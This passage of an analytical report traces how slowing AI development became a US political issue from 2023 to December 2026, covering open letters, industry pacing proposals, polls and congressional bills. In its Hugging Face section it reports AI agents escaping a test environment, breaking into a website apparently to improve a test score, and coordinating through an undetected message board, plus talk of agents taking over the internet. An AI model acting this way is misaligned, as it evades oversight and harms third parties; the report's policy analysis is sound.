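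The process that once made ministers do more now gives opponents a regular occasion to attack the policy. Repealing the Climate Change Act would take a new law but no special majority, so a Conservative government that controlled the Commons could repeal it using the same powers that let Labour pass it easily in 2008.

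## How slowing AI became a political issue, 2023 to September 2026

In March 2023, an open letter called for AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The companies did not act on it. By September 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies were publicly calling for development to slow down. This was much less than the letter had called for, since they meant to keep building more powerful systems at a slower pace.

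### Two appeals to stop

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the 2023 letter soon after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to agree on safety rules during that time. They called on governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies would not pause quickly.

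No leading company paused. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that current systems are much more powerful than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify but did not explain how, so it drew some public attention to the problem without offering a workable proposal.

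In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though TIME noted that nobody from Meta had. Signing was easy because the statement did not commit signatories to anything.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, in a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across domains. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and strong public support for building them. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

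The statement called for a narrower moratorium than the one proposed in 2023. Companies could have kept improving their systems until the systems came close to superintelligence, and the statement did not specify who would decide when that was. It contributed mainly to the politics stream, because a legislator of either party who wanted to support a moratorium could now point to allies on their own side.

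### Anthropic asks for the option to pause

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that its new Mythos Preview model was too powerful to release to the public. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them. Officials who had heard only forecasts of danger could now track a count of actual flaws. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) suggested that the Trump administration's opposition to international AI rules might be softening as models began to find and exploit security holes. But officials alarmed by Mythos would not necessarily consider a halt, because the obvious remedy for faulty software is to repair it.

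Anthropic itself raised the possibility two months later. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's own systems. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark admitted that counting lines overstates the real gain. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. This had not fully happened yet, but if it did, they wrote, faults that are rare in today's systems might become more common with each generation, until people lost control.

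Favaro and Clark did not ask anyone to stop. They thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and they set out what a credible pause would need:

- several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions;
- each would have to be able to check that the others had really stopped;
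- the agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

If other leading developers slowed down or paused in a way that outsiders could verify, Anthropic expected to do the same. The company also promised to research the systems this would require. This began work in the policy stream, but the result was still a list of requirements rather than a proposal that met them. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that countries took decades to build the inspection arrangements for earlier arms treaties.

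Some of the press coverage blurred the difference between wanting the ability to pause AI development and calling for a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public, was "urging an industrywide pause". Tom's Hardware was openly sceptical of a company that talked about pausing AI while teaching its own AI to build itself. Clark explained the idea on CNN by comparing the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

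Clark was acting as a policy entrepreneur. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that he wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they began hearing about it in earnest. Officials who already understand the problem can act sooner when a policy window opens.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had escaped from a closed test environment. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, apparently to get a better score on the test. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

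This was a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. It did little harm, the harm fell on a small community of specialists, and OpenAI learned of it before the public did. More details came out over the following weeks. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that could use what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company detected the board only after the break-in.

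The incident mattered because of what people thought it foreshadowed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later argued that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who doubts that abilities will grow so quickly can treat the incident as a security lapse. But it gave people who feared a loss of control an actual event to cite, not just thought experiments. Many of them were already discussing how to slow AI down, and Birkland's work suggests that events have more effect under those conditions.

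Like the software flaws, the incident supported several remedies. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pressed Anthropic about three similar incidents of its own. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances while it withheld the logs. The letter dealt with disclosure and safeguards, and a company could meet Casar's demands in full without slowing its AI development.

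### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too quickly for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. These tools would presumably include ways to check what companies are training and institutions to settle disputes about it.

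The employees wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down or stop later, but did not ask anyone to do either yet. Their statement did not mention the Hugging Face incident, and it reads more like a continuation of Anthropic's June argument than a response to the break-in. The incident probably got them a larger audience.

The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. A copy of the list made on launch day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic, which had made the case in June, supplied nearly half of them. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. The total later reached 1,386.

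The request was modest enough for people with different aims to support. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only internationally and that a badly designed version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves without waiting for the government. The signatories would probably have given very different answers if asked when to use the tools.

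Others in the industry disagreed with the whole approach. The week before, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had promoted a letter arguing that openly available models were the path to safety. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The Next Web also quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down.

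### A resignation and a call to slow down

On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. The employees had instead asked the government to act. Each group may have been right that it could not slow development alone, but their appeals left largely unsettled who would set the limits.

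Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

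On 12 September Amodei called for AI development to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what could go wrong. He proposed three steps.

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
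2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult, so it would need government support.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

Only the first step was ready to begin. Regulators have a model for it in the resident supervisors who already work with banks. A later agreement on speed would depend on the evaluators' findings. The second and third steps were goals that still lacked rules.

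Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is odd given Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did so. The two positions are compatible only if Anthropic wants the option of a pause but thinks nobody should use it under present conditions.

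Amodei also said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. That argument is reasonable for safety experiments but less convincing for verification, because governments could have started working out how to monitor large training runs in 2023, however weak the models were. The lack of such methods was one of the main obstacles to a slowdown in 2026.

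Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said he would commit to similar outside oversight. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The next day, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Senior people in the industry were already moving toward support for a slowdown before Coxon resigned. Altman had spoken in late July of discussing the "need" to slow AI. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), written two days before the resignation, quoted Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* nevertheless described the company heads as having "suddenly begun" to call for a slowdown after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have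 affected the timing of Amodei's essay, and it surely enlarged the essay's audience.

### What the public wanted

Most Americans were uneasy about the speed of AI development before any of these events. In *The Economist*'s May 2026 YouGov poll, 71% said that AI was moving too fast (TechRadar, *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*). In the September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pollsters ask different questions, so the lower figure does not prove that concern fell, but the polls give no sign that the Hugging Face incident or Coxon's resignation made a relaxed public worried. Most of the worry came before those events, just as most of the worry about nuclear power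 came before the Three Mile Island accident.

Support for a halt depends heavily on the question asked. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 American adults conducted from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place"; 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found 64% in favour of an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, but its result is close to Verasight's.

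The same Future of Life Institute poll found even more support, 73%, for slow and heavily regulated development. Many respondents must have supported both ideas, although companies would stop development under one and continue it under the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summed up its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who must choose between a pause and no pause may pick the pause because it is the closest option to a slowdown. Verasight's wording also made agreement easier by mentioning experts and describing the pause as temporary. The polls are therefore good evidence that people want a slowdown, but weaker evidence that they want a halt.

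High levels of concern also don't show that voters rank AI above other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But people can call many things important without choosing a candidate based on them. To measure priority, pollsters have to make people choose between AI and issues such as prices, health care or immigration, or ask them to name the country's main problems without prompting. Support for a pause doesn't measure priority either, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention was popular but waited years for a vote.

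Concern about AI may also be about its more immediate effects. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press he worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job, and data centres had become an issue in several election campaigns. A candidate could respond to either complaint without limiting the most capable AI systems.

The lack of a party divide was more helpful to supporters of a slowdown. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, and concern about its speed crossed party lines. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center saw "real potential rewards to either party" that could persuade the public it had the right approach. This was closer to the situation in Britain before its parties began competing on climate than to that in the United States in 2009. But the British parties had a simple bill to compete over,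 and the campaign to slow AI had no such bill.

### Did insiders count for more?

The people making the appeals became more powerful between 2023 and 2026, and with one exception their requests became weaker.

| Date | Who appealed | What they wanted | Would development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Researchers and public figures | A pause of at least six months in training systems beyond GPT-4 | Yes, at first voluntarily |
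| October 2025 | A broad public coalition | A conditional ban on superintelligence | Only for superintelligence |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | A verifiable way to slow down or pause | Perhaps later |
| July 2026 | 1,134 company employees | Government help in building tools to set the pace | Perhaps later |
| September 2026 | Amodei, backed by Altman and Musk | Outside evaluators and coordinated limits on speed | No |

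The insiders were taken more seriously. The 2025 statement had more than 35 times as many signatories as *Pacing the Frontier*, including some of the world's most cited scientists, but it did not lead the heads of the companies to call for a slowdown. Insiders can describe what the newest systems do before anyone else has seen them. It is also awkward for officials to dismiss a danger as science fiction when the people selling the product are describing it.

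However, that comparison cannot separate the effect of who spoke from the effect of when they spoke. By July 2026 AI was much more capable than in 2025, and an incident had just made the danger easier to imagine. Company heads had already signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and development continued as before, so insider status alone was evidently not enough.

Coxon offers a narrower comparison, because he was one of the 1,134 people on the July launch-day list for *Pacing the Frontier*. In September he was repeating a warning that, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, people had made many times in various forms. This time he used much blunter words, and he had given up shares in Anthropic to say them, leaving two months before they would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. An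 insider's warning seems to carry more weight when the insider gives something up to make it, though one viral post is weak evidence for a general rule.

A case for a law that relies on insiders weakens if they change their minds, as happened in the recombinant DNA debate. Company leaders could do the same, or decide that their own safeguards are now good enough. They have also made a slowdown the respectable position, which leaves campaigners for a halt arguing against their supposed allies.

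### Advantage or a trap

Many critics doubted that the companies meant it. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky answered the July statement with "They could just stop". Others suspected that established companies wanted rules that newer rivals could not afford to meet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but objected to letting him set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf thought the industry should not regulate itself even if Amodei was sincere. Much of the public is similarly suspicious. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly.

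The companies reply that competition keeps them from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each earn 10 if both slowed down and 6 if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would earn 2 and the other 14. Each company then earns more by racing, whether its rival slows down (14 instead of 10) or races (6 instead of 2). So both race and earn 6, although both would prefer 10. A rule binding both would solve the problem, which is why a company might sincerely ask for regulation while continuing to race.

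Anthropic also argued in June that if one company paused alone, the others would carry on, and the main effect would be to change which company led. This is quite a good answer to Sinofsky if the aim is to stop the whole industry, but it does not excuse everything a company does in the meantime. Anthropic could invite outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, as it did in September, and it could share the logs that Casar wanted.

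The argument also does not rule out self-interest. The example treats the two companies as equals, but a limit that holds companies in their current positions benefits the leader more. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a competitor in third place could read it as an admission that the leader would keep its lead. The same rule might both reduce the danger and protect the leader's profits, so a commercial motive does not show that the danger is invented.

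The companies' actions on actual legislation are better evidence of what they want than their essays are, as the climate debate showed. An AI company that believes it is trapped in a race should want a binding law, including one that outsiders enforce and that narrows the leading company's lead.

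## Washington's response, September to December 2026

The company heads who called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 said they could not manage one without the government. President Trump turned them down the next day, and Republican leaders in Congress told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Some legislators kept working on the problem. By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. One, which neither chamber had voted on, would let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

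### The president and the Speaker say no

On 13 September, reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also said "we can put guardrails", but he named no rule he would accept.

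His social media posts were harsher. He called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also claimed that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. That may be true of fraud or hacking, but no federal law limited how fast companies could develop AI, which was what they were asking about.

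Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was calmer at first, saying on the day of Trump's remarks that AI needed "some guardrails" and that industry leaders should come to "one big meeting". Two days later he told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves, but that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge over China. Amodei had said he was not proposing to halt development, so Johnson was rejecting a stronger measure than the one the company heads wanted.

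Johnson also argued that companies that want to slow down should simply do so. He didn't answer the companies' objection that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Congress also had very little time or attention for AI. The midterm elections were on 3 November, and members were about to go home to campaign. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, criticised Republican leaders for letting members leave for the last part of September. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote, citing the tight timetable and other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, three days after the heads of the leading AI companies had called their own industry dangerous.

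Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, disagreed with the president and rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to write its own rules before Congress turned some of them into law. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee responsible for technology, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. She was not involved in negotiating the bill.

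### One senator blocks the "kill switch"

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that passing an AI bill in the ordinary way would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He thought he had found a way around this timetable. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch", a means of shutting it down that the company, not the government, would control.

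He therefore asked for unanimous consent. Under this procedure the Senate can pass a bill very quickly, with no debate and no recorded vote, but any senator can block it by objecting.

On the evening of 16 September Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to the AI "kill switch" bill. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) gives both men's arguments. Kennedy worried about recursive self-improvement and wanted people to be able to turn off a system that had escaped their control. Paul thought that such an open-ended rule could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

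Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" for the Senate to regulate a whole industry in one day. His complaint about the procedure was fair, but it would have been more persuasive if Congress had been holding the longer debate he wanted. Kennedy, however, saw "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything about AI, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

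The bill would not have slowed development even if it had passed, because a kill switch stops a system that is already running but does not prevent its owner from training the next one.

Other bills had also stalled. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control, and Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. A House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran went further than Kennedy's because it would also have let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

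### The Sanders–Casar bill

The only bill that would clearly have imposed a halt came from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and released it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. He proposed the ban before Coxon resigned or Amodei called for a slowdown, so the bill was not a reaction to either.

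It combines several measures:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions.
- **A moratorium.** Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
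- **Licensing.** After the pause, companies would submit their plans before developing an advanced system and would need the department's approval before releasing it.
- **Diplomacy.** The department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

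The bill's reach depends heavily on its definitions. The early summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the test in the finished bill as whether a system exceeds human cognitive ability. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person. If Brockman was right, the early summary's wording might have banned a product already on sale.

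The list of warning capabilities has the same problem. The list is sensible because regulators could act on something they can test for, without waiting for superintelligence. But chatbots can already deceive people in some circumstances. Unless the department set a threshold for how well or how often a system had to deceive, a ban on the capability could cover many existing products. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

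The moratorium would end when the department finished its rules, not on a fixed date, and the department would remain afterwards. The weakness is that the president chooses who runs the department. A president who opposed the pause could appoint a secretary to write lax rules within weeks, while one who favoured it could let the rule-writing take years.

On China, Sanders and Casar's bill would stop American companies first, with negotiations during the pause. The Byrd–Hagel resolution on climate change took the opposite approach, making American limits depend on limits elsewhere. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the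 Soviet Union.

### Who supported the ban, and who held back

Sanders's main argument was that if company leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. His office also noted that Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause or delay its models if they outpaced its safeguards, and that Meta and OpenAI had since made similar commitments. Sanders presented the bill as holding the companies to their word, but they had promised to stop only if their own safeguards proved inadequate, and the bill would stop them regardless. Casar replied that no other industry gets to set rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

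Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe". These endorsements show that some insiders, though not how many, wanted much more than the tools for pacing that 1,134 of their colleagues had asked for in July.

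The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same dangers, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal, so his disagreement may have been as much about the order of events as about the goal. The group's refusal still hurt the bill, because a senator looking for a reason to ignore it could now say that even people who feared superintelligence thought it went too far.

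The bill had almost no chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and its sponsors surely knew it. But it could be useful without passing. The 2025 statement against superintelligence had left open who would decide when a system was too close to it, and the bill addressed that question by proposing a department, an approval process and penalties. In Kingdon's terms, this moved the idea some way through the policy stream, where specialists can now criticise and redraft it. The bill did less to solve the hardest technical problem, how an inspector would detect a forbidden project.

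### Self-regulation under a new name

Tech executives came to the White House on 29 September, two weeks after Johnson promised a meeting, and signed an accord. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) described it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

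Trump signed his own order the same day. It replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake".

The order may matter because a new name can change an issue's policy image. Campaigners had spent years using "superintelligence" to mean a future system that might escape human control. The government now uses nearly the same word, approvingly, for all AI. Someone who has picked up the official usage may think a proposal to "ban superintelligence" is a proposal to ban chatbots. Anyone drafting such a ban will have to define the term with unusual care.

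On 4 October Carter (2026) reported, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, that the new force would be led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and would include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Putting an intelligence chief in charge settled, for the time being, a dispute over which part of government should handle AI safety. In September Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had argued against leaving it to the national security agencies, because she wanted the work done publicly, by the Commerce Department.

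The administration then demanded more of developers than Trump's September posts, which called the danger a hoax, had suggested it would. By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and the administration was informally reviewing new models. Hashim and colleagues write that compulsory approval before each release would "in effect" formalise what the administration was already doing. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators as a first step and a limit on speed as a second, but the White House announced no such limit.

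It is hard to say why the administration acted. The software flaws that Mythos found and the July break-in at Hugging Face both gave security officials reasons to want new models examined more closely, but officials could want that without agreeing that development was too fast.

### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the result alone doesn't show that voters wanted to slow AI.

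AI was a campaign issue, but much of the argument was about data centres and their effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Trump kept supporting their construction, while candidates from both parties distanced themselves from it. In early September, former president Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI. His suggestions included a safety plan, protecting children and preparing for job losses. Only the safety plan has much to do with the speed of frontier development, and it would not necessarily slow it.

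Possible presidential candidates acted quickly once the industry's warnings were in the news. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed an order on 18 September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI on 22 September. Neither step amounted to support for a halt.

AI money went to both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political funds whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, favours light national rules. Public First, which Anthropic has helped to fund, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A legislator who votes for strict rules can therefore expect wealthy opponents but may also attract wealthy backers. Neither network campaigns for a halt, so a candidate who wanted one would have needed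 other funding. Transformer expects AI spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed what the two sides spent in the midterms.

Both parties were already preparing for that contest. A poll published by Transformer in early December found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Alongside it, Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to give voters the safeguards they were asking for, and Moran argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. This partly resembles Britain in 2006, when each party feared looking worse than the other on climate. But if Moran's offer of safeguards without a slowdown satisfies most worried voters, competition between the parties could produce a lot of regulation without limiting the speed of AI development.

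### Three bills in December

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a large change from the summer.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that only seven weeks passed between that draft and the bill, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with Trahan and other members of both parties. The original bill required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of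 state rules. The bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which some Democrats and safety advocates disliked. Trahan's revised version drops that provision. Obernolte does not back the revision for now, though Trahan says they are still talking.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
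| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Government can block a dangerous model | Company needs approval | Model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
| Limits on the speed of development | None | None | Regulator can set them |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors have circulated for comment. It differs from the other two bills in what officials could do before a model is finished. Evaluators would test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. A licence to release a model does little about the risks inside the company that built it, where an unreleased system may already be writing code for its successor. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against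 other people.

Under its most unusual provision, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, the step that worried Anthropic in June and the company employees in July.

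Those powers would be hard to use well. To limit the growth of capabilities, officials would need a measure that companies could not easily game, and companies would have an incentive to favor tests on which their models improve slowly. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count but may not reflect the danger. Suppose a company used 100 units of computing power on its last model, and CAISI allowed 20% more each year. If AI-assisted research doubled what the company could get from each unit, it could do work that used to take 240 units with 120. The limit would fail to stop the sudden, AI-driven acceleration it was meant to prevent. The oversight rule looks more promising in that case because it applies to the automation directly.

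CAISI could try to use the draft to order a halt by setting the permitted growth at zero. A company would almost certainly sue, arguing that a power to limit growth is not a power to forbid it. The Environmental Protection Agency's retreat on power stations in 2026 is a warning, because the agency itself decided that an old law had never given it the authority it had previously used. The draft does give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous activity, and these would take effect almost immediately.

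Most of the other provisions would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028, later than some forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers. The bill would also allow CAISI to set limits on speed but not require it to, so an administration that wanted to win a race with China could leave the power unused.

### How far the proposals got

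By 4 December both a slowdown and a halt were on the governmental agenda, in that legislators had drafted bills and argued about them in public, but neither was on the decision agenda.

| Proposal | Would it slow or stop development? | How far it had got by 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | No | Decision agenda for one evening, then blocked |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | No | Governmental agenda |
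| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, with a ban and a moratorium | Governmental agenda |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Only by blocking particular models | Governmental agenda |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, if officials used their powers | Governmental agenda, as a draft |
| White House accord | No | Signed, but voluntary |

The proposals that got furthest would have required the least of the companies. Kennedy's request was on the decision agenda only in a technical sense, since any one senator could block it. No bill that would slow development had come even that close to a decision.

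Several people could stop a bill to halt frontier AI development. Committee chairs can decline to take it up, and the Speaker and the Senate majority leader can keep it off the floor. In the Senate it would normally need 60 votes. The president could then veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the bill became law, the commerce secretary and the head of CAISI would decide how firmly to apply it.

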